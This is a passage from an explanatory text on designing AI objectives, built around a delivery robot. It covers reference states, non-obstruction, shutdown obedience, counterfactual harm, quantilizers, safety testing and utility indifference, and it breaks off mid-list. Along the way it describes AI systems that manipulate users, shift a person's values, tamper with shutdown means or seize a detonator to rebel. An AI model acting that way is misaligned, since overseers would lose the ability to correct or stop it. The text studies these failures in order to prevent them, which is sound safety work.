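Frommann deliberately chose reference designs that were worse than available alternatives on both costs, 99 for each of two trade-off curves. One set of rules, which counted designs near the reference as desirable and penalised undesirable ones, selected the poor reference itself in all 198 cases. Another set counted designs as desirable if they beat the reference, tolerable if they were near it and undesirable if they were worse. In all 198 cases, it found a design that improved on the reference without worsening either cost, and that could not be improved further on one cost without worsening the other.

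Other rule sets stayed at the reference because Frommann broke ties by choosing the design closest to it. If every rule leads to "tolerable", the formula gives ½ to every design to which the rules apply. The objective is then indifferent among those designs, but the tie-break made it appear to favour the reference.

Ignoring the reference was also unreliable. One objective that scored costs on a fixed scale always produced an efficient design, but on one curve only 47.5% of these designs improved on the reference without raising either cost. A rule that no one be made worse off would reject the others if the two costs fell on different people.

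These calculations involve two costs and no AI agents, and the first set of rules settled on the reference only when the study also defined "desirable" and "undesirable" relative to it. The point still applies to the robot. If the owners want their chairs back where they were, the old arrangement is a target. The outcome in which the robot stays parked is a minimum, and an objective that rewards resemblance to it will favour leaving the parcel where it is.

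### Questions for choosing a reference

1. Is the purpose to find out what the system caused, or to decide whether the result is good enough? What would have happened anyway can answer the first question even if it is terrible. The second needs a state that the people affected would settle for.
2. Would they be pleased if the system did better than the reference? If so, it is a minimum, and the objective should not reward closeness to it.
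3. Who or what else will change things while the system works? If the answer is nobody and nothing, a record of the starting state may be enough.
4. What happens if the system stops halfway? A robot carrying hot soup downstairs needs a fallback such as putting the pan down safely, because "do nothing" may mean dropping it.
5. What would people do if they didn't have the system? An owner who would have fetched the parcel in 80 seconds loses out from a 90-second delivery, though it beats an idle robot.
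6. Can the system lower the standard by its own actions? Under a step-by-step comparison, an agent that has left the door open faces a default in which the vase breaks. Fixing the reference before the system starts prevents this.
7. Can the system reach the reference at all? If not, the designer has to choose a lower one or give the job to somebody who can climb the stairs.

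## Stating the acceptability requirement

The condition v(x) ≥ v(r) treats the stakeholders as if they shared one set of values and knew in advance what would happen. After fixing the reference state r, a designer must still decide whose values count and how much risk each person must bear.

Suppose the delivery robot works in a block of twelve flats, and in the reference state nobody switches it on. Eleven residents are each waiting for a parcel worth 12 to them. One of them also owns the vase in the hall, which is worth 100 to him. The twelfth resident works nights, expects no parcel and loses 1 if the robot wakes her. The robot can drive through the vase, squeeze past it with a 1% chance of breaking it, or take the back corridor and wake the night worker. The figures below are average changes from the reference state.

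| Plan | Total for all twelve | Vase's owner | Night worker | Acceptable in total? | For each person, on average? | For each person, in every case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 32 | −88 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Past the vase | 131 | 11 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Back corridor | 131 | 12 | −1 | yes | no | no |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

### One person's ruin and everyone's veto

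Driving through the vase raises the residents' utility by an average of 2.67, so a requirement on the total allows it, even though the vase's owner loses 88. Utilities also have no natural unit, so the designer could multiply the owner's numbers by 10, which would lower the plan's total from 32 to −760. Comparing each person's utility only with their own reference value avoids this problem.

Averages over chance can also hide a large loss. Squeezing past the vase is worth 11 to its owner on average, but he ends up 88 worse off on one trip in a hundred. A robot that makes the trip 100 times has a 63% chance of breaking the vase.

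The strictest version, which protects each person in every case, allows only keeping the robot parked. The night worker's loss of 1 is enough to block the delivery of eleven parcels worth 132 in total. Vetoes like hers become more likely as the number of people grows. If each person independently has a 1% chance of losing something from a plan, the chance that nobody loses is 89% in a block of twelve, 37% for 100 people and 0.004% for 1,000.

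Compensation can sometimes avoid the veto. If the eleven recipients each give the night worker something worth 0.2, she gains 1.2 overall, they each keep 11.8, and the back corridor passes even the strictest test. This works only if she would accept the exchange, and the owner of an heirloom might not accept any. A designer could instead ignore losses below some small margin, but then a thousand trips could each impose a small loss on the same person.

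Counting only the person who gives the instructions avoids these difficulties by ignoring everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated gridworlds where an assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. Helping the user reduced the bystander's agency in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. These figures come from small artificial worlds and do not estimate how often this would happen in a real block of flats, but they make it hard to assume that an assistant that is good for its user is harmless to the neighbours.

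### Non-obstruction

A designer may not know what even one person wants. In 2020 Alex Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, proposed a requirement for this situation, called non-obstruction. Let S be a set of goals the person might have. For each goal P in S, let pol(P) be the plan the person would follow if P were their goal, and let V_P be the expected value of that plan, as measured by P. The AI is non-obstructive on S if

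V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off) for every P in S.

Turner's definition concerns one person with many possible goals, but the same inequality works for many people. If S contains the goals of all twelve residents, the inequality gives the same results as the column "for each person, on average". The only actions that pass are squeezing past the vase and staying parked.

Whether a plan passes depends on which goals S contains. If S contains only the goals of the ten residents who have a parcel coming and no vase, all the plans pass. If S includes a burglar's goal of stealing the vase, a robot that scares burglars away is obstructive. If S includes the goal that no robot should ever run, every running robot is obstructive. The designer therefore has to exclude some goals, and in doing so decides whose interests count.

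A robot that follows one fixed plan will rarely suit every goal in a wide S. If it always leaves parcels in the kitchen, it gets in the way of anyone who wants them in the hall. A robot that asks and then obeys can suit both goals, because the person's instructions depend on their goal. Turner used this idea to explain why people want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down without resistance or manipulation.

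One critic objected that the definition relies too heavily on pol, the account of how people would pursue each goal. If the designer assumes that people always pursue their goals well, the robot could post a notice in the basement that it will drive through the vase at noon. A perfectly attentive owner would read the notice, move the vase and receive his parcel, so the robot would meet the requirement even though the real owner never goes to the basement.

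Assuming that people make mistakes leads to a different problem. Suppose the residents want to rearrange the hall but do not know whether they will care more about speed or quiet. Without the robot, they would choose a layout worth 100 if they want speed and 40 if they want quiet. The robot knows a layout worth 99 for speed and 90 for quiet. If telling them about it would lead them to choose it, non-obstruction forbids the robot from telling them, because they would get 99 instead of 100 if they want speed. People who aim at the wrong target often achieve a few goals very well and the rest badly. Non-obstruction protects the high values for those few goals, even where giving up a little of one would greatly improve the rest.

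The better layout passes if the definition allows a small margin, for example by requiring the AI to preserve only 98% of what each goal would have achieved without it. The critic agreed that a margin would handle the likely cases, but neither he nor Turner had a rule for setting its size. Turner also replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI designs, and that nobody should expect an AI to calculate pol for every goal. That is a fair answer to the practical objection, but without a margin the helpful suggestion is still an obstruction under the definition.

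### Obedience, vigilance and being indispensable

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what non-obstruction requires when people can ask an AI to shut down. In their model the AI acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI responds. Two properties turn out to be central:

- The AI is obedient if it is certain to shut down whenever the person asks.
- The person is vigilant if they ask whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down.

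Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and keeps the person vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change to the person's values and behaviour that leaves the person vigilant. An obedient AI with a vigilant person is non-obstructive because the person asks it to stop whenever continuing is worse than stopping, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Conversely, if the AI would ever disobey or let vigilance lapse, one can construct values for the person under which that failure is arbitrarily bad.

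An AI that works out people's values and stops only when it should may fail this test. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what they ask, but shuts down whenever the user's original values call for it. For a user who simply wants the chatbot to obey, its behaviour has an expected value of −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction has a loophole that Turner's does not, because it uses a different reference state. Turner compares the outcome of running the AI with the outcome of never switching it on, while Carey and Everitt compare it with the outcome of shutting the AI down after it has acted. Suppose the robot rewires the front door so that it opens only while the robot is running. The residents are at −5 with the robot running and would be at −50 if they shut it down, so a vigilant resident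 leaves it on. The robot is non-obstructive by Carey and Everitt's definition, since −5 is more than −50, but obstructive by Turner's, since the residents would have been at 0 if they had never switched it on.

To close the loophole, Carey and Everitt add a third condition, caution, which requires that shutting the AI down leave the person with an expected value of at least 0, their required minimum. If an obedient and cautious AI keeps the person vigilant, running it is at least as good in expectation as shutting it down, so its expected value is also at least 0. But this guarantee still allows a gain in one good to offset a loss in another. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that such an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

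Checking vigilance and caution also requires knowing what the person values. A designer who knew those values exactly could build an AI to maximise them and would have much less need for shutdown requests. The theorem is therefore more useful for judging proposed designs than for creating new ones.

### Putting other people in the reward

Other researchers write people's interests into the objective itself. The simulated kitchen, in which an agent learned to leave things in order for the next cook, used this method. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent the following total:

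α₁ · (its own reward) + α₂ · F(s),

where s is the state in which it finishes and F measures how well others can do from there. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". Since the agent may not know who comes next or what they want, it has a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The researchers propose three versions of F, with s₀ as the starting state:

- Expected return: F(s) = Σ P(V) · V(s)
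- Worst case: F(s) = the lowest V(s) among those with a positive probability
- Losses only: F(s) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s₀))

In one experiment, six agents enter a gridworld one after another, each by a different door, to play with the same doll. Under the expected-return version, the first agent left the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case version, it left the doll in the best place for the agent furthest away. Under the version that counted only losses, it put the doll back where it had found it, because any move would have made things harder for agent 6. An agent that considered only its own future visits left the doll by its own door.

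The losses-only version comes closest to the acceptability requirement, because one person's gain can't offset another's loss. It also gives the agent no reason to be generous. In the kitchen, an agent using expected return preheated the oven for the next cook, but the losses-only version would not have rewarded that help.

None of these versions guarantees that the result is acceptable, because F is only one term in a weighted sum. Raising α₂ makes the agent more considerate, but only up to a point. In a crafting game, a small positive value was enough to make the first agent return a key that the second one needed. At high values, the first agent also fetched materials for the second, but their average reward fell because the first lost more reward than the second gained.

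Giving weight to particular people can also leave someone else worse off. In another test, a route to the exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. An agent that gave the owner no weight took the short cut, and with a weight of 1 it walked around. With a weight of 10 it spent 50 building a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer way too. The night worker has the same complaint about the back corridor.

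### When people believe the wrong thing

Some side effects leave the physical surroundings as they should be but change what people believe. *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith's (2023) talk on joint work with Klassen and Alizadeh Alamdari, divides them into several types. If someone secretly eats the cake you were saving, you falsely believe you still have it. If someone changes your password, you no longer know it. Even a true belief can do harm when it combines with a false one. Someone who hears, correctly, that the shopping centre is open may go there believing it is safe when it is full of people with a dangerous infection.

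An objective such as "1 if delivered" is indifferent to all of this. The robot could leave a parcel safely behind a door where its owner never looks, and he would assume it was lost and order another. McIlraith argues that effects on beliefs may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect beliefs, which makes these effects harder to predict and detect. That seems right for the vase, since its owner will notice the pieces on the floor sooner than a mistaken belief. McIlraith again proposes that the agent consider how its actions affect what others can do later. To calculate those effects correctly, the agent has to predict what people will do given what they believe, including their mistaken beliefs.

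The owner may also have false beliefs, so v has to reflect how he would judge the outcome if he knew what had happened. If he has not yet heard about the broken vase, he may say he is perfectly happy with the delivery, but his approval does not make the outcome acceptable.

### The same survival rate with more harm

Doctors often care about whether a treatment killed a patient or merely failed to save them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an objective that counts only survivors is indifferent between them. For every 100 patients, the results are:

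| | Survive with or without treatment | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment | Die with or without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it, case by case, with a default action such as giving no treatment. If U is the person's utility, then

expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]
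expected benefit = E[max(0, U(action) − U(default))].

Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, and treatment 2 has 0.1. The difference in expected utility between an action and the default is always the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

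These two quantities also make the choice between averages and individual cases precise. An action is acceptable on average if its expected benefit is at least its expected harm, and acceptable in every case if its expected harm is zero. For the owner of the vase, squeezing past it has an expected benefit of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 and an expected harm of 0.01 × 88 = 0.88.

A designer can choose a point between the two by maximising U − λ · harm, where λ is how averse to harm the system should be. Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of aripiprazole doses. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the usual optimum, giving up 2% of the drug's effect removed 90% of the expected harm.

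Penalising risk is not a substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the trade that adds $10, and if it is averse enough to risk, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, relative to a default of leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return.

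Richens and colleagues also prove a general limit on factual objectives, which score only the context, the action and what actually happened. They call an action strictly harmful if another action causes less harm and has at least as high an expected utility. Suppose that, among the default action and two others, no action's worst result is better than another's best. Then for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to results makes a strictly harmful policy optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. A strictly harmful policy is never optimal for an agent that maximises U − λ · harm, with λ above zero.

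The theorem establishes that such a change exists, but not how likely it is. Outcome data alone also cannot measure harm, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The harm of 0.1 for treatment 2 rests on the assumption that the treatment is as likely to kill patients who would have survived as those who would have died. If it kills only patients who would have died anyway, its harm is 0, and if it kills only those who would have survived, its harm is 0.2. A trial would produce the same survival rates in all three cases. The agent therefore needs a causal model, and an error in the model could make a harmful action look safe. The measured harm also depends on the default, and choosing a default raises the same questions as choosing any other baseline.

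### Now or on reflection

People's values can change, and an AI system may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant follows her first request, it overrides what she wants now. If it aims for her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than helping her eat better.

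Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's values should count. One of their test cases is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he rates it at +100. A system that adds up the ratings he holds at each step gets −100, then +100, then +100, so converting him gives a positive total by the third step. A system that uses only his final rating converts him even if it has just one step to act. Using his initial rating protects Bob, but it fails Derek, who longs to be a poet and would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed Derek's original ambition would keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

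Their own proposal closely resembles the acceptability requirement. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every set of values the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where θ stands for one possible set of values and EU_θ is the expected total reward according to it. The optimal policies of the other seven objectives can all be worse than inaction by some of the person's possible values. But this condition gives each possible version of Bob a veto, much as the strictest test did for the twelve residents, and in his case only inaction survives.

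Ignoring the values that Bob would have only because the system manipulated him requires a way to identify them, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics does not provide one. The same numbers could describe a boy who hates the piano until a patient teacher turns him into someone who would hate to have missed it. Anyone who wants to allow the teacher's influence but not the system's has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate and write that judgement into the requirement.

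## Checking every outcome the objective tolerates

The acceptability requirement applies to every outcome in the tolerated set T, so we check it by comparing the worst outcome in T with the reference state. For the robot with the objective "1 if delivered", the worst outcome is B, at −96. Adding a thousand safe routes to T would make a typical delivery much better, but the robot would still fail the check.

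### The least welcome choice

Programmers who prove software correct use the same rule. Morgan, in *Programming from Specifications*, treats a specification as a contract between a client and a programmer. In one of his examples, the programmer must find a y that is a square root of x. If x is 4, both 2 and −2 satisfy the contract, so a client who needs the positive root has to specify it.

Edsger Dijkstra built such open choices into the programming notation he set out in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975). The computer scientist Jayadev Misra recalls in *Demonic Nondeterminacy* (2003) that he asked Dijkstra why anyone would want them. Dijkstra sketched a program that finds the larger of two numbers, x and y. If x ≤ y, it may return y, and if y ≤ x, it may return x. When the numbers are equal, both rules apply and nothing determines which one the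 computer follows, but the result is correct either way.

Misra was unconvinced. He was used to automata theory, where a machine with a choice always takes a branch that leads to success, if there is one. Computer scientists call this angelic nondeterminism. Dijkstra's version is demonic, because the programmer has to assume that the computer makes the worst possible choice at every stage. Misra changed his mind after hearing Tony Hoare lecture on programs that wait for a message from any of several others. The programmer can't control which message comes first, so the program has to work for all of them. *The Angels and Demons of Nondeterminism*, from the programming newsletter Computer Things, describes the resulting standard, under which a system has a bug if even one possible path violates a property.

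This pessimism is reasonable even for a delivery robot that has no preference for annoying its owners and might break ties with a fair coin. The owners don't control how the robot breaks ties, and a software update could change the method. A small new term in the objective can also settle the choice for the worse, as the penalty of 0.01 per second did.

The pessimistic check also saves work later. Misra and Mani Chandy found that a proof that one program with open choices was correct also covered a family of programs that settled those choices differently, provided that a condition called fairness held. Similarly, if every outcome in T is acceptable, the designer can change the tie-breaking rule without repeating the check.

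### Maximisers, satisficers and quantilizers

T depends on both the objective and how the system selects outcomes. With the time penalty, a maximiser tolerates only D, while a satisficer with a threshold of 0.4 also tolerates A and B. Of these three, only A is acceptable. Raising the threshold to 0.45 leaves only D, while lowering it to 0 adds R to the three. T includes the maximiser's optima at any threshold the robot can meet, so if a maximiser fails the check, a satisficer with the same objective fails too. The satisficer may still break fewer vases than the maximiser, but only if something other than the threshold steers it towards A.

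Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule that limits how often a system picks extreme options. Her motivating example is a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash (abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as a record of what human couriers do. It ranks those actions by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

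The quantilizer chooses each action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If hidden costs are never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are costly. Taylor also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the cost except an upper limit on its average under the base distribution, no other rule can guarantee an equally low expected cost and get a higher expected score.

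Suppose the couriers' record consists of 98% A, 1% B and 1% D, and q is 0.1. D scores highest, so all of it falls within the top tenth and makes up 10% of the draws. A and B tie for the other 90%. Under the tie rule in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), they split it in proportion to the base, so A gets about 89.1% and B about 0.9%. The vase breaks on about 11% of trips, below the bound of 2%/0.1 = 20%. Other values of q give the following results.

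| q | Chance of a broken vase | Bound | Robot's average score | Owners' average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.401 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 0.402 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 0.41 | −6.8 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 100% | 0.45 | −46 |
| 0.01 | 100% | none | 0.5 | −95 |

Copying the couriers (q = 1) is best for the owners here, and any q below about 0.33 is worse on average than leaving the robot parked. Yet the robot's score rises all the way down the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism of quantilizers in general, describing the risk level as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the cost. Another objection is that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build other quantilizers, so the limit may not carry over to a system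 it creates or to an improved version of itself.

A quantilizer does much better when plenty of ordinary actions are better than average and harmful ones are very rare. Suppose a fifth of the couriers' trips use a side door, take 50 seconds and leave the vase intact, while one trip in 10,000 takes 40 seconds by going through the vase. The rest are like A. With q = 0.2, the robot uses the side door almost every time and breaks the vase on one trip in 2,000, whereas a maximiser would break it on every trip.

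The bound applies only to a single draw. If the robot makes three decisions in a row and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base. The robot should therefore draw whole plans, but there are usually too many to rank. An approximation that needs less computation is to sample ten plans from the base and take the best. In the first example, this breaks the vase on about 10.5% of trips.

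All three selection rules leave B or D in T. The quantilizer only makes them less likely, so it can satisfy a requirement on average risk but not one that covers every outcome.

### Aiming for a target

In an aspiration-based design, the user says which results would be satisfactory and the system tries to land among them, without treating more as better. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of someone who wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. With a apples, o oranges and a total cost of c, the aspiration set is

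c ≤ o + a = 10, with o and a at least 0.

The agent has a model of its surroundings and works in four steps:

1. It calculates a range of average totals that it could achieve from each state.
2. It picks one action freely and several others that would pull the average in different directions.
3. It chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the overall average inside the aspiration set and make the freely picked action as likely as possible.
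4. After acting, it shifts the target, shrinks it if necessary, and repeats the process from the new state.

Dima and colleagues prove that the average totals end up in the aspiration set if the set is reachable and the model is correct. An agent asked for "at least e" on a single measure starts as a satisficer. But when its target shrinks, the upper end can fall below the maximum, and from then on the agent avoids maximising where a satisficer might maximise.

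The guarantee concerns averages. If A and D are the only ways to deliver and the owners ask for an average of 56 seconds, the robot has to choose D 40% of the time, and the vase breaks on each of those trips. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to restore the average global temperature could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. If the robot's owners instead asked for an average between 55 and 60 seconds, the robot could always choose A, but it would not have to.

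Users can also set limits on the probabilities of events, such as at least a 95% chance of delivery and at most a 1% chance of a broken vase. The second limit protects the vase only because somebody mentioned it.

For things that nobody has mentioned, Dima and colleagues suggest using the free choice in step 2 to favour cautious actions. The agent could stay close to what a human would do, or choose at random among adequate actions, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. It could also avoid states with a high "disordering potential", their term for the greatest entropy (a measure of unpredictability) that the agent could give to the sequence of future states. From a state where the agent can move to any of n final states, the disordering potential is log n.

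None of these criteria is reliable alone. Breaking a vase, for example, could lower the disordering potential, because an intact vase can later be broken or spared while a broken one offers fewer possibilities. Simpler criteria that look only one step ahead have also failed. In one example, an agent's target is 14 apples by the end of a week, and it can harvest at most six a day. One criterion meant to discourage extreme actions made it harvest six on each of the first two days. Another made it delay and then harvest at the maximum rate near the end. Dima and colleagues recommend combining several criteria and using them only to make some actions more likely than others, because strictly minimising a safety score would again be optimisation.

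The method has only been worked out for finite environments in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. The agent could also meet its own target while causing another system to maximise something, which the aspiration set does not rule out.

### Adequate outcomes

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on low-impact AI, has argued that a designer who cannot find the right objective should look for a range of objectives whose results are all adequate. Suppose one function measures how far a person's preferences are satisfied and another measures their pleasure, and an AI maximises

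m · preferences + (1 − m) · pleasure.

Armstrong expects the results to differ greatly as m goes from 5% to 95%, but none to be disastrous. At m = 0 people would be happy but have no say in anything, and at m = 1 they might get everything they chose and be miserable. He thinks few people would risk everyone's survival to move m within the middle range.

One critic asked why m = 5% is far enough from zero. The critic argued that if preferences are what really matter, and moving from m = 1 to m = 5% halves how well the future satisfies them, the loss is as bad as a 50% risk of extinction. Armstrong replied that human preferences are too poorly defined for any value of m to be the true one, and that losing something they care about bothers people more than gaining it pleases them. He concluded that a good compromise should give every preference some weight, but conceded that the argument was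 still informal.

Armstrong's idea of adequate outcomes resembles the acceptability requirement, since it also tolerates many different results and tries to exclude the bad ones. But its standard is much lower: an outcome is adequate if it avoids disaster and is clearly better than what an AI with a random objective would produce. An outcome with a broken vase easily meets that standard, so it suits decisions about humanity's future better than small decisions, such as how to move through a hallway.

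### Asking which side effects people mind

A designer can have the robot ask the user which changes are acceptable instead of trying to predict every objection. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a room into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The robot treats the unknown features as forbidden until the user says otherwise. This rules out unapproved changes to any feature in its model, but it may leave the robot with only a slow plan, or no plan at all.

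Asking about everything would be tedious, so their first algorithm finds the features worth asking about. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a room with carpets, boxes and doors:

1. It plans as if it could change every unknown feature. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It plans again without crossing the carpet. The next best route moves a box and opens a door, which makes both of those relevant.
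3. It continues to rule out combinations of relevant features until no plan changes anything new.

In the example, this leaves four features: the carpet, two boxes and one door. A third box and another door never matter, because no best plan would touch them. The four features have 16 possible combinations, and the algorithm could skip 11 of them because an earlier plan already covered them.

If the user will answer only a few questions, a second algorithm picks the set of questions with the smallest regret, meaning the most the robot could lose by not asking a different set of the same size. Suppose crossing the carpet would save 30 seconds, leaving a door open would save 20, and the robot can ask only one question. If it asks about the door, the user might forbid leaving it open but would have allowed crossing the carpet, so the robot would lose 30 seconds. If it asks about the carpet,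 it can lose at most 20 seconds this way, so it should ask about the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random positions. Their algorithm always found the best set of questions, and it was much faster than exhaustive search as the number of questions grew. A simpler method that added questions greedily did nearly as well when the robot could ask very few questions or almost all of them. It fell furthest behind with four questions and ten relevant carpets.

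A badly chosen question wastes time but does not make the robot less safe, since the robot still changes only what the user has approved. This is an advantage over a distance penalty, where a badly chosen weight can lead the robot to break the vase. The robot also asks only about things that a good plan would disturb, so the user answers fewer questions than in an audit of every attribute.

The method needs a correct model with every relevant feature. If the vase isn't in the model, the robot won't ask about it. The work also grows exponentially with the number of relevant features. The user has to answer in advance and without context, so they may approve opening a door without realising that the cat will get out.

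Sometimes every plan changes something the robot has not asked about. For that case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, try to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible. Such a proof is also useful, because the designer then knows to leave the robot parked or change the task.

### Comparing a new policy with the old one

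When a system already works tolerably well, its present policy can serve as the reference state. A method for safe policy improvement replaces the old policy only if the evidence supports

P(value of new policy ≥ value of old policy) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of error, for example 5%. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed tests of this kind that use records of the old policy, so nobody has to try the new one first. The tests give each recorded trip more or less weight depending on how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it. If a cautious estimate of the new policy's value is still too low, the system keeps the old policy.

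Suppose the old policy took the short way on 100 of 1,000 trips and broke the vase once. A new policy would take the short way half the time, so each recorded short trip counts five times when estimating its breakage rate, which comes to 5/1,000, or 0.5%. But this estimate rests on a single breakage in 100 short trips. With 95% confidence, the risk on the short way could be as high as 4.7%, which would give the new policy a breakage rate of over 2%. The owners accept at most a 1% risk on the short way, so the robot should keep its old policy until it has more evidence. If the old policy had never taken the short way, the records would contain no evidence about its risk.

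Romain Laroche and colleagues apply this caution to each decision separately. Their method changes the policy only where the records contain enough examples of an action, and otherwise copies the old policy. The robot could learn a faster way through a hallway it uses daily and keep its old behavior in one it rarely visits.

Both methods compare averages, so a new policy can pass while treating one resident worse. They also measure value only from what the records contain. If the company recorded delivery times but not breakages, a policy that goes through the vase would pass with high confidence.

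### Three hundred clean runs

The simplest check is to run the system many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability p on each independent run, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean runs, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs is roughly 3/n at this confidence level, so showing that a robot breaks the vase less than once in 10,000 trips takes about 30,000 clean runs.

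The 95% figure applies to a single test, and it weakens when a designer tests many versions and keeps one that passes. If a designer tests 20 versions that each break the vase on 1% of trips, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. It is safer to test the chosen version again with new runs.

Even a single honestly run test does not check every outcome. A failure rate of 1% would mean about ten broken vases in 1,000 trips. Sampling also shows only what the robot did, and its objective can tolerate other outcomes. A robot with the objective "1 if delivered" could deliver safely 300 times because its search happens to consider A before B, then break the vase on every trip after an update reverses that order.

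Harder optimisation causes a similar problem. Suppose a robot chooses D once in 1,000 runs and A the rest of the time, so it has a 74% chance of completing the 300 test runs without choosing D. The designer then trains it further on the score with the time penalty. One common formula for the result multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(k × score) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where k measures how strongly the training optimises the score. D scores 0.1 more than A, so the robot chooses D on 13% of runs with k = 50 and on 96% with k = 100. The objective has not changed, but the 300 clean runs no longer give a useful upper limit on how often the robot chooses D.

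*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the same kind of shift for an imperfect reward shaped partly by people's judgements. In a simple two-outcome example, optimisation lowers the rate of truly acceptable results even though the reward seemed to predict them well during training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe unless people have supplied an astronomical amount of information about what they want. The paper also proves that some imperfect objectives lead to better results than people achieve today if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The same objective can therefore produce good results in a weak system and disastrous ones in a strong system.

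Moving the robot to another building can also invalidate the test, because even the worst objective in the earlier table would complete 300 clean runs in a building where no short cut passes a vase. Morgan's specifications include a precondition, a statement about the starting state, and guarantee nothing if it is false. The designer should attach a precondition to a test result too, stating the version of the system, the strength of its training and the kind of building, and should repeat the test when any of these changes.

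## Making an agent indifferent to an event on purpose

Because tests can miss an unacceptable outcome, people also need to be able to stop a running system or give it a new goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this interruptibility and adds that an agent must not be able to tamper with the means of stopping it. Most objectives give the agent a reason to tamper. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that an agent that scores 0 once it is switched off can do better by preventing the shutdown if it expects a positive score from continuing, or by switching itself off if it expects a negative one. It is indifferent only if it expects exactly 0.

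Utility indifference adds a correcting term to the objective so that the agent gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely.

### Equalising the two sides of an event

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person who can set off explosives to destroy it if it turns against people. Before rebelling, a capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would have no motive to do so if it valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful rebellion. But a designer who knew how much the AI valued rebellion could just make that value very low, so the method has to work on an objective too complicated for its designer to understand.

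In a later description of the idea, Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, replaces the explosives with a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire. Somewhere on the wire a random event X either lets the signal through (X = 1), as it almost always does, or blocks it (X = 0). If u is the original utility, the construction has five steps:

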